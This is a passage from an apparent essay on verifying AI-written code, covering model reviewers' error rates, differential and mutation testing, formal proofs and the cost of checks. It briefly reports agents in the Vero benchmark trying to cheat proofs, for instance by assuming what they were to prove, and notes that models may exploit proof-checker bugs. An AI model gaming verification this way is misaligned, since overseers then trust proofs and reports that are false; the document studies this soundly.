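A reviewer that can run the code should have a better chance of finding mistakes, and Cuadron and Gupta tested this. They took 109 wrong implementations by each of ten models and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations without knowing which model had written them. A reviewer could write and run its own tests, with up to 45 minutes of computing time, before accepting or rejecting the code.

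| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs in which it accepted only the correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
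| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

Most of the reviewers were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code. From its figures, it must have given the correct and wrong versions the same verdict in about 84% of the pairs, compared with the 52% expected if the two verdicts were independent. Its verdict apparently depended more on the request than on the code.

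Even the best reviewer's approval is worth little. Suppose 5% of an agent's submissions are wrong, as on single requests in BOBA-Bench. If Opus 5.5 accepts a submission, the chance that it is wrong is:

0.05 × 0.770 / (0.05 × 0.770 + 0.95 × 0.922) ≈ 0.042

The review has lowered the risk from 5% to 4.2%. A rejection is more informative because it raises the risk to about 13%, but about six in seven rejected submissions would still be correct.

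A second reviewer may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives limits on how often two judges accept the same false claim. The rate can't exceed the better judge's error rate, and it can't be lower than the product of the two error rates unless one judge tends to be right where the other is wrong. For Opus 5.5 and Opus 5, the limits are 77% and 68%. If their errors were independent, pairing Opus 5.5 with the strict GPT-6 Astra would reduce the share of wrong code that both accept to about 31%, but at least one of them would reject about 62% of the correct code.

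Some reviewers were also more likely to accept their own code, although nothing in it identified the author. The three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations and 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected their own correct code less often than other models' correct code. A reviewer would do this without deliberately favouring itself if it interpreted an unclear request the same way as the author.

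The labels in this experiment are imperfect. Faulty hidden tests may account for about a sixth of BOBA-Bench's failures, and some code counts as wrong only because it broke an earlier feature, which a reviewer of the current request could easily overlook. But even if a sixth of the "wrong" implementations were correct and Opus 5.5 accepted all of them, it would have accepted 72% of the implementations that were actually wrong.

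### Finding where a run went wrong

A reviewer may do better with the whole record of a run, including the agent's reasoning and the output of every command. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 such records from software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each. When no error message pointed to the mistake, agents caught it on their own in only about one run in seven.

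Six models then tried to find the first mistake. On failed software runs, which averaged 28 steps in the full collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, picking the exact step in 26.8% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7.2%. GPT-5.5 did best on computer use, with 32.3%. These scores are well above chance, and the models often came close. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 49% of the software runs, which could leave a human reviewer with much less to read.

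When the models judged only whether a software run had failed, GPT-5.5 tended to flag runs and Opus 4.6 tended to pass them, as in BOBA-Bench. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed runs and about 55% of the correct ones, an estimate based on its published precision. Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failed runs and about 17% of the correct ones.

Rahman and colleagues found that models can learn to locate mistakes. They trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. The reward needed some care, because most steps in a run are correct. Let R_c be the share of correct steps that the model labels correctly, and R_i the same share for incorrect steps. A model that calls every step correct has R_c = 1 and R_i = 0:

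average: (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5

product: 1 × 0 = 0

Rahman and colleagues used the product as the reward for failed runs, because the average would give the model half the maximum reward even if it found no mistakes. They also added a smaller reward for correctly judging whether the whole run had failed.

Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models, including in scientific work, which its training had left out. It can also choose the best of several attempts at a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, they succeeded 78.0% of the time, only 1.2 points more than a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Choosing among attempts is easier than approving one, because the chosen attempt only has to be better than the others, and Scout will pick one even if all of them are wrong.

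### Comparing independent solutions

Running several solutions on the same inputs can expose errors without a reviewer or a known correct answer. If two programs give different outputs for an input that has only one correct output, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) based a measurement on this observation in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*.

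Suppose a model writes two programs, A and B, independently for the same request. Let X be a random input and f(X) the correct output. The incoherence I is the probability that the two programs disagree, and the error rate E is the probability that one program is wrong:

I = Pr[A(X) ≠ B(X)]

E = Pr[A(X) ≠ f(X)] = Pr[B(X) ≠ f(X)]

Whenever A and B disagree, at least one of them differs from f. The probability of disagreement therefore cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of being wrong:

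I ≤ E + E, so E ≥ I/2

For example, suppose a model's sorting functions drop repeated numbers 30% of the time, and half of the test lists contain repeats. Two functions disagree if exactly one of them has the fault and the list has a repeat:

I = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21

The error rate must be at least 0.105. The actual rate is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, but calculating the lower limit doesn't require knowing the correct output.

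Valentin and colleagues tried this on 590 short Python problems with 16 models. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and the test harness ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. Disagreement between the programs' outputs flagged 69% of the problems on which some programs were wrong in one benchmark and 66% in the other. The user can tell from the disagreement that a problem needs attention, but not which of the ten programs is wrong.

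The method gives no false alarms as long as each input has only one correct output. If a request leaves something open, such as the order of customers with the same name, two correct programs can disagree. That disagreement may still be useful, because it reveals a choice the user didn't make.

Generating more programs per problem catches more errors. With GPT-4o, two programs flagged 33% to 40% of the faulty problems, and 50 flagged about 82%. Ten more C compilers would cost nearly $200,000 at the price of Carlini's, but about $444 at the price of the later one by DeepSeek V4 Flash. The method may therefore become practical for large programs, although Valentin and colleagues tested it only on short functions.

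### When every solution has the same fault

Agreement is much weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error. If all the sorting functions drop repeated numbers, they never disagree, so the incoherence is zero even though the error rate is 50%. Incoherence is highest when half of the programs share a fault, and it falls as the fault becomes more common. In Valentin and colleagues' experiment, programs for problems with no disagreement still gave wrong outputs an average of 19% of the time in one benchmark and 5% in the other, compared with 30% and 11% for all problems.

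*NeuroSym-Cal* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a related problem "confidence saturation". If a system measures confidence by the share of solutions that agree, ten solutions with the same mistake get 100% confidence, just as ten correct solutions do. Liu and colleagues tried to tell the two cases apart by asking the model to rate its finished code from 0 to 100, then using a small trained network to combine this rating with the amount of agreement and a few facts about the code, such as its length.

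On recent programming contest problems, this reduced one model's expected calibration error from 0.115 to 0.072. The self-rating contributed little of that improvement, since the same system without it reached 0.082. It also barely improved the ranking of right and wrong solutions, raising the AUROC from 0.799 to 0.805. A model that has written the same mistake ten times seems to lower its confidence only slightly when it rereads the code.

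Using different models helps if they make different mistakes, but in BOBA-Bench's chains, different models often failed at the same request. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families on 198 hard science questions, and all four gave the same wrong answer to six of them. Two of the six questions were questionable, but the errors on the other four came from a shared assumption or convention. In one, every model gave an energy per mole, while the expected answer was per gram. Models could also agree on the wrong rounding rule when writing a program.

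Requiring the solutions to take different forms may reduce such coincidences. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate requirements into formal specifications, either twice into the same language or once into each of two deliberately different languages. When both translations were wrong, they agreed less often if the languages differed. This approach is promising, but it doesn't help if the requirement is ambiguous and the model interprets it the same way both times.

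Even when a warning is justified, the model may not be able to use it. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points in 11 of 12 set-ups when small models rewrote code they seemed unsure about. Rewriting after a verification step raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points. A model told only that it seems unsure may replace a correct program with a wrong one.

### Hunting for bugs in LLVM

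Models can be very good at finding other people's bugs. In January 2026 Justin Lebar, a compiler engineer, worked with Codex on a tool that generates random programs to test LLVM. They found five bugs in a few weeks. In May, as Lebar reports in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026), newer models wrote a similar tool for Nvidia's compiler without Lebar reading any of its code. Within three days it had found 40 programs that the compiler translated wrongly, though some probably exposed the same bug.

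Lebar then asked Claude to start 50 subagents at a time and have them look for bugs by reading LLVM's source code. They reported a bug every four minutes in the part that produces code for AMD graphics chips, and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors. In a few hours they found hundreds of plausible bugs, at a cost of more than $10,000.

Lebar had checked only about 20% of the x86 reports when the article appeared. Some were mistaken, and the real bugs were less serious on average than those from the random programs. But one alarming bug let LLVM split an atomic store, which writes a value to memory in one indivisible step, into two writes. Another thread that reads the value between the two writes gets half of the old value and half of the new one. This would rarely happen, so random testing would probably have missed the bug.

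These results don't contradict the poor reviews in BOBA-Bench, because the tasks are different. To show that a program has a bug, an agent needs one input on which it goes wrong. To certify the program, it has to rule out such an input among all possible ones. A search can also succeed even if each searcher is weak. If each of 50 agents independently has a 5% chance of noticing a certain bug, the chance that at least one notices it is:

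1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The same 50 agents would also produce many false reports. This matters less for a compiler, because the meaning of the source program is fixed. Someone can run the reported example and discard the report if the source code allows the result. BOBA-Bench's reviewers could run code too, but they had only a prose description to check the results against. When one of their tests failed, the mistake could be in the code, the test, or the reviewer's reading of the request.

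Nobody knows how many bugs Lebar's agents missed. They were still reporting bugs at the same rate when Lebar stopped the search, so the hundreds they found don't show that few remain. LLVM is also a huge program with many bugs to find, whereas a reviewer in BOBA-Bench had to notice the particular fault in one small change.

A model reviewer is most useful when it has to produce an example that fails. For the type checker that lets one cell hold two types, the example is a three-line program. Anyone can run it and see that the result is wrong, whichever model suggested it. But if 50 agents look for such a program and find none, the type checker may still be unsound. cuzzo, who built the language CLEAR with models, also found them better at pointing out flaws in a design than at designing.

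## Checks that do not depend on the model's judgement

Searching for inputs on which a program fails doesn't require a language model. Deciding whether the program fails on a given input doesn't require one either, if the result can be checked with another compiler, a general rule or a proof checker.

### Comparing compilers

Differential testing gives the same input to two or more programs that should behave identically and looks for differences. Yang, Chen and colleagues used it with Csmith, a random program generator, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Csmith was later one of the random generators that exposed silent errors in Claude's C Compiler.

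Csmith generates a random C program that ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. A script compiles the program with several compilers, runs each version and compares the checksums, so nobody needs to know the correct one. With three or more compilers, if one produces a different checksum from the majority, that compiler probably has the bug.

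Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. One LLVM bug affected conditions such as "x is 0, or x is less than −3". The compiler could drop the first half if 0 were less than −3, because the second half would then cover it. But LLVM compared the two constants as unsigned numbers, and the 32 bits that store −3 then represent 4294967293, which is greater than 0. LLVM therefore reduced the condition to "x is less than −3", which is false when x is 0.

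GCC's own test suite had missed many such bugs, although it ran 75% of the compiler's lines. Adding 10,000 random programs raised that share by less than half a percentage point. A test can run a faulty line without triggering the fault, so an agent's report that its tests ran nearly every line of its program is only weak evidence that the program is correct.

The vote among compilers fails if most make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw this happen, or even saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong checksum. They suggest this is because most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal form of the program, which differs from one compiler to the next. Two compilers written by the same language model may be less independent.

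Established compilers still contain bugs that such methods can find. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) combines language features that have caused trouble before into new test programs. It found 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM, and the developers have confirmed 106 of them.

### Test programs with only one correct result

If a program's output differs between two compilers, that is evidence of a bug only if the program has a single correct output. The 1999 version of the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it prescribes no result, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which it allows several.

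Two compilers can produce different outputs from the same program without either being wrong. Suppose x is 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, and a program prints whether x + 1 is greater than x. With one compiler, the program adds the numbers, gets −2147483648 because the value wraps round, and prints 0 for false. Another compiler relies on the rule that a valid program never overflows a signed integer, so its version skips the addition and prints 1.

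Csmith avoids this by putting each risky operation inside a small function that checks the numbers first. It also analyses each program while writing it, and discards any new piece that could, for example, read a variable that no longer exists. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code exist because of this requirement.

In programs that use floating-point numbers, the order of operations can change the result. For example, in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, because the sum is rounded back to 10^16. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Compilers for machine-learning programs often reorder sums, so testers have to allow small differences in output, and this tolerance can hide small bugs.

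*XLA from the Trenches* (2026), an account of testing a compiler, reports that early random tests produced far more false alarms than real bugs. Even a 5% false-alarm rate made engineers ignore later reports. Agents running the tests without guidance also tended to collect crashes, which are easy to detect, instead of silent errors.

### Shrinking a failing program

A random program that exposes a bug is usually too long to be useful in a bug report. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the programs that exposed the most crashes averaged 81 kilobytes. Test-case reduction shortens a program automatically. The reducer deletes a piece and runs the comparison again. If the outputs still differ, it keeps the deletion; otherwise, it restores the piece. It repeats this until it can't remove anything more. Regehr used a reducer called C-Vise on the programs that Claude's C Compiler had miscompiled.

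Deletions can also introduce undefined behaviour. If the reducer shortens `int x = 0;` to `int x;`, the program may read `x` before giving it a value. The outputs may then still differ, but because of the undefined behaviour rather than a bug. The reducer therefore has to check after every deletion that the program is still valid. The badly reduced program that misled Codex had acquired undefined behaviour in this way.

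### What a clean run shows

Suppose a compiler miscompiles a proportion p of the programs that a generator writes. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For Regehr's overnight runs of 200,000 tests, the bound is 3/200,000, or 0.0015%.

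A clean run of this size can miss a rare bug. Yang and colleagues tested LLVM 2.8 on a million random programs and measured a wrong-code rate of about 0.0002%. At that rate, a run of 200,000 programs would have no failures about two thirds of the time (0.999998^200,000 ≈ 0.67). The bound also applies to each program separately. If the 2,844 C files in the Linux kernel resembled the generated programs, a compiler with a failure rate of 0.0015% would miscompile at least one of them about 4% of the time.

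More importantly, the bound covers only programs like those the generator produces. In 2011 Csmith generated no programs with recursion, strings or floating-point numbers, so a compiler that mishandled every recursive function could have passed any number of its tests. After each repair, the count must also start again with new programs.

### Testing a language that has no other compiler

Testers can check an implementation of a new programming language without knowing in advance what a random program should print, if they state rules that every correct implementation must obey. Property-based testing checks such a rule on many random inputs. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then compares the two outputs.

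Whether a test catches an error depends on which rule it checks. The function `sorted(set(xs))` is a faulty way to sort a list because it removes duplicates. It still passes tests that the output is in ascending order, that sorting twice gives the same result as sorting once, and that shuffling the input doesn't change the output. It fails a test that adding a number to the input makes the output one item longer, but only when the test adds a number already in the list.

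For a new programming language, one useful rule involves the parser, which turns source code into a tree that represents its structure. If a printer turns trees back into source code, then parsing a printed tree should return the original:

parse(print(t)) = t

The tree for 8 − (3 − 2) evaluates to 7. If a printer leaves out the brackets, it prints 8 − 3 − 2, which a correct parser reads as (8 − 3) − 2, and that equals 3. The trees differ, so the round-trip test exposes the bug. But if the parser wrongly groups subtractions from the right and the printer follows the same convention, the test passes even though the language calculates 8 − 3 − 2 as 7 instead of 3.

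Metamorphic tests can change whole programs. Renaming a variable throughout, adding a function that nothing calls, or putting a command inside `if true` should leave the output the same. The tester can also compile each program with and without optimisation and compare the results, as Regehr mentions for Csmith. This comparison exposes errors in the optimiser, but not in parts that both modes share, such as the parser. It would have found nothing in Claude's C Compiler, because that compiler's optimisation settings have no effect.

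Testing a type checker requires random programs that the checker accepts. The tester runs them in a slow interpreter that labels every value with its type and stops when a program attempts an operation that the checker should have ruled out. This could expose the cell that holds two types, but only if the generator produces the right combination of features. If one accepted program in 100,000 contains that combination, 200,000 programs have an 86% chance of including at least one that does. If one in ten million contains it, the chance is 2%.

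If a type checker were tested only on whether the programs it accepts go wrong, a checker that rejects every program would pass. The tester therefore also needs valid programs that the checker must accept.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test.

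For example, the function `fits` below decides whether a whole number fits into a signed 32-bit integer, which is the question that Claude's C Compiler got wrong when it divided unsigned numbers:

fits(x) = (−2147483648 ≤ x) and (x ≤ 2147483647)

An agent tests that 0 fits and that 5,000,000,000 does not. These two tests catch only two of the following six faults:

| Fault | Caught? |
|---|---|
| "and" becomes "or" | Yes |
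| The upper limit is missing | Yes |
| The lower limit is missing | No |
| x ≤ 2147483647 becomes x < 2147483647 | No |
| −2147483648 ≤ x becomes −2147483648 < x | No |
| The upper limit becomes 4294967295, the largest unsigned value | No |

The mutation score is 2/6, or 33%. Every missed fault involves a limit, and no test uses a value near it. Adding tests for the smallest and largest numbers that fit, and for the numbers just beyond them, raises the score to 100%.

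Some of the changes that a mutation tool makes don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them, and someone has to identify and exclude them from the score. A high score also doesn't show that the tests check for the right results. Suppose a sorting function wrongly drops repeated numbers, and the agent's tests require it to. If the tool replaces `set` with `list` in the function, the function becomes correct, but the tests then fail and the tool counts this as a fault caught.

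### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal verification covers every possible input, including those that no test would try. Someone writes a precondition P, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition Q, which relates each input to acceptable outputs. For a program f, the theorem to prove is:

for every x, if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

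But the checker compares the program only with P and Q. If Q requires only that the output be in ascending order, the function that drops repeated numbers has a valid proof, and so does one that always returns an empty list.

*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a model's specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. The verifier accepted the function, but the precondition excluded characters such as "+" that the function should handle. For a lower-case letter, the postcondition required only that the result be some capital letter, so a program that turned every lower-case letter into Q would have passed too.

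### Proofs written by models

Models have become good at writing long proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The 7,800-line proof took about 96 hours. Human experts had needed several months for a 5,300-line proof about a closely related stage, but the model could use theirs as a template.

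*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) mentions a project closer to language design, in which Ilya Sergey and AI coding assistants took less than a month to complete a 39,000-line Lean proof about the rules of the Move language's borrow checker. (A borrow checker is a part of a compiler that prevents unsafe uses of memory.) In November, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reported that parallel coding agents had moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

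Success is less certain when an agent has to write and verify a whole project. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 projects with fixed specifications and 90 minutes for each. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects (63%). Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Some specifications may have gone unproved because the program violates them.

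In five runs, agents replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications and was easier to verify. The results were correct but less efficient. Graders also have to guard against false proofs. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unfinished, they rejected 14% because the agent had tried to cheat, for instance by assuming what it was supposed to prove.

Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy. These proofs exposed several errors in the benchmark that human reviewers had missed, but they can't expose a wrong specification that is possible to satisfy.

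### When the model also writes the specification

Most people who delegate a program describe it in ordinary words, so someone has to translate the description into a formal specification. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested whether a model can do this. They built formal specifications for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help:

| What the agent had | Tasks that passed the hidden tests |
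|---|---|
| The task description only | 85.0% |
| Verification tools and a specification it wrote itself | 84.8% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| Verification tools and a correct specification | 95.1% |

The agent did better when it was given a correct specification, but not when it wrote its own. Part of the gain may come from extra information, because the model that wrote the correct specifications had seen the developers' solutions and the hidden tests. The researchers screened the specifications for hints about the solution, but any correct specification will answer questions that the task description leaves open.

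In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications that Opus 4.8 wrote passed an audit by other models. Those that failed usually covered only some of the required behaviour. An agent can prove that its program meets such a specification even though the program leaves out part of what was requested.

Ma and colleagues also looked for faults in the patches that had passed the hidden tests. A model wrote new tests for each patch, and a test counted only if the patch failed it and the developers' solution passed it. This check lowered the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%, so almost a third of the accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' solution on some input. Some of these differences may not be mistakes, since a task description may allow more than one behaviour.

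A specification can also copy the bug it should expose. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a programming problem and a C program and asked for a specification, without saying whether the program was correct. For 903 wrong programs, each of three models wrote a faithful specification only about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5's specifications let 33 of the wrong programs pass verification, and 27 of those specifications had copied the program's mistake, according to the researchers' automatic classification.

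That is under 4% of the wrong programs, which sounds reassuring. But only 126 of 500 correct programs (25.2%) passed, because most of the specifications contained errors or were too hard to prove. If half of all submitted programs were wrong, the share of wrong programs among those that passed would be:

0.037 / (0.037 + 0.252) ≈ 0.13

About one verified program in eight would still be wrong. The models in this experiment had one attempt and no extended thinking, so an agent with time to revise should do better. When Wang and colleagues let the models revise their specifications after seeing the verifier's response, the share of successful specifications for wrong programs rose from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than before.

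Specifications can seem worse than they are when the proofs used to test them are hard to find. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested specifications by trying to prove that they accept correct outputs, and used mutants of the correct program to produce outputs that they should reject. The best model's specifications passed on 28% of 164 short problems. But the models often failed to find the proofs, so even specifications by human experts passed the proof check on only 30%. The low score is therefore a poor measure of how good the model's specifications were.

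An existing program can sometimes replace a written specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents write a faster version of a program and prove that it is equivalent to the original. The same approach would suit translating an old COBOL system, but it does not help when the program has no earlier version.

### Specifications that leave no choice

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, tackle incomplete specifications by requiring a further proof. Programmers in their language Djinnlang write only specifications. A translator turns these into statements for the verifier Dafny, and a model writes the program and the proofs. Besides proving that the program is correct, the model must prove that every valid input has an acceptable output and that no input has two different ones:

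if P(x), then some a exists with Q(x, a)

if P(x), Q(x, a) and Q(x, b), then a = b

A specification of sorting that requires only an ascending output would fail this test, because both [1, 2] and [1, 2, 2] would be acceptable for [2, 1, 2]. If the specification instead requires each output number to be larger than the one before it, and the output to contain exactly the values that occur in the input, then [1, 2] is the only acceptable output. This specification is unambiguous but still wrong for a user who wanted to keep the repeated number.

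To catch such errors, Henniger and colleagues recommend stating the same intention in several ways. Their specification for printing a whole number calculates each digit and also requires that each character lie between "0" and "9". If the programmer types 100 instead of 10 in the calculation, the two contradict each other, and the proof that an output exists fails. This works only if the programmer doesn't make the same mistake in both statements.

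Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra received specifications for a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small language. Both models completed all 256 required proofs and programs. Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and used about $1,026 of computing at list prices, including one round of making the programs faster. GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and used about $47, but its programs were much slower. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's improved solver took 47.8 seconds, while Fable 5.1's took 0.13 seconds.

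The translator is itself written mostly in Djinnlang, and GPT-6 Astra implemented it from 4,088 lines of specification. The work required 2,106 programs and proofs, took several days and would have cost about $1,950 at list prices. Failed proofs exposed four bugs in drafts of the specification.

People still have to read the specification, and it may be no shorter than the program. For GPT-6 Astra's first Sudoku solver, the specification had 70 lines and the program had 76. For its first compressor, the specification had 81 lines and the program had 72. The translator's implementation had 4,715 lines, only 15% more than its specification, though Henniger and colleagues deliberately repeated themselves in that specification. The main benefit seems to come later, when a model rewrites the program to make it faster and nobody has to read the new version to know that its outputs are the same.

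### What lies outside the proof

A proof about a program's outputs doesn't guarantee that the program will finish in a reasonable time or within the available memory. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor had a complete correctness proof, but it crashed on a 4-megabyte text because it ran out of stack, the memory a program uses to keep track of its function calls.

Yang and colleagues' tests of CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof, show where such gaps lie. Their tool, Csmith, found six silent errors in the part that first processes the source code, which the proof didn't cover. Two more bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. It left out the rule that a certain number in an instruction has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert could produce invalid instructions. The assembler rejected these, so the errors weren't silent. The tests found no bugs in the verified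 optimiser in six years of processor time, although other compilers had most of their bugs in that part. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to cover more of the early stages.

Programs that agents write and verify seem to follow the same pattern. Ten agents built lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved in Lean that decompressing compressed data returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude, which did not know about the proofs, tested lean-zip with 105 million runs. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the unverified part that reads ZIP archives. It also found a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

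The proof checker can have bugs too. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the Lean team's account of a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it in July 2026. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, the small core that checks every proof. The team published a fix an hour after the bug report. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, that let a bogus proof appear as checked.

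Bugs in a proof checker are a greater concern when a model writes the proof. A human mathematician is unlikely to stumble on one, but a model trying to get a proof accepted may attempt thousands of strange constructions. Checking the finished proof with a second, independently written checker reduces the risk, and amounts to differential testing of proof checkers.

### Costs and human work compared

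| Method | Cost | What it exposes | What a person must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential testing | About 200,000 tests overnight on the repaired C compiler | Crashes and differences in output on generated inputs | A second implementation and a generator of valid inputs |
| Property-based and metamorphic testing | Similar, but each rule takes thought | Violations of the chosen rules | The rules and a generator |
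| Mutation testing | A run of the tests for each inserted fault | Gaps in the tests | The correct result for each new test |
| Formal verification | $47 to $1,026 for three small programs in Djinnlang | Any departure from the specification, on any input | A correct specification, and a judgement about what the proof can leave out |

The costs aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues put theirs at less than $1,000 per bug, including salaries and equipment for the whole project. The figures for Djinnlang cover only the models' work, not the time people spent checking the specifications, which a model wrote for the three small programs. As models make programs and proofs cheaper, this checking will probably account for more of the total cost.

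## When to delegate and how much to check

Checking takes computing time, a colleague's time or the user's patience. How much a user should check depends on how likely the work is to be right and how much damage a mistake would do.

### A rule for a single check

Let p be the chance that the work is right, and L the loss if the user accepts it and it turns out to be wrong. Suppose a check costs c, catches a share d of the errors and never rejects correct work. The expected cost is then:

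without the check: (1 − p) × L

with the check: c + (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L

The check lowers the total, and so pays for itself, when:

c < (1 − p) × d × L

The agents in BOBA-Bench got 95% of single requests right, so take p = 0.95. If a check catches 80% of errors and a mistake would cost $10,000, the check is worth at most:

0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400

That would pay for a few hours of a programmer's time. The user still faces an expected loss of $100 from errors the check misses (0.05 × 0.2 × $10,000), which is part of the cost of delegating. The rule also leaves out the cost of repairing the errors that are caught. If a repair costs $1,000, catching the error saves only $9,000, and the check is worth at most $360.

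A second check is worth far less than the first. Work that has passed the first check has about a 1% chance of being wrong (0.01/0.96), so an equally good second check is worth about $83. The second will rarely be as good, because similar checks tend to miss the same errors. Someone who has already had a model read the code will probably learn more by running the program than by asking another model to read it.

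### Mistakes that other work depends on

The loss grows when later work builds on the mistake. Suppose an agent gets a chain of 20 requests, and each later request costs $500 to redo if an earlier one turns out to be wrong. For a mistake in the first request that nobody notices until the end, the loss is:

L = $10,000 + 19 × $500 = $19,500

A check on the first request is therefore worth up to $780, while the same check on the last request is worth $400. The difference would be much larger for a compiler's parser or type checker. Users who can make only a few careful checks should make them early, on the parts that the rest of the program will use.

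Fixing an error found in the finished program may mean changing most of it. Many people still wait until then to inspect the work, which is understandable, since a parser on its own does nothing that a customer could look at.

### Checks that raise false alarms

Some checks also reject correct work. Let f be the share of correct work that a check rejects, and a the cost of each false alarm, such as the time a programmer spends looking for a fault that doesn't exist. The rule becomes:

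c < (1 − p) × d × L − p × f × a

False alarms matter more than they seem to, because most of the work is correct and any of it can set one off. In BOBA-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 23.0% of the wrong code it reviewed and rejected 7.8% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra caught 59.6% and rejected 58.4%. If a false alarm costs $500 and the other figures stay the same, their reviews are worth:

Opus 5.5: 0.05 × 0.230 × $10,000 − 0.95 × 0.078 × $500 ≈ $78

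GPT-6 Astra: 0.05 × 0.596 × $10,000 − 0.95 × 0.584 × $500 ≈ $21

Opus 5.5 is the better reviewer here even though it misses more than three quarters of the errors. GPT-6 Astra would be better if a false alarm cost less than about $380.

Users rarely know these quantities exactly, but they can estimate p from their own record of similar work, and d by planting known faults and counting how many the check finds. They usually have to guess L. A rough guess is often enough, because the rule gives a few dollars for a throwaway script and thousands for a payment system.

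### How often delegated work is good enough

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

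An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using if the client can recognise a failure. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, an attempt by an agent costs $20, and the client needs $50 worth of time to judge the result. If the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer only when it fails, the expected cost is:

October 2025: $70 + 0.975 × $600 = $655

November 2026: $70 + 0.587 × $600 ≈ $422

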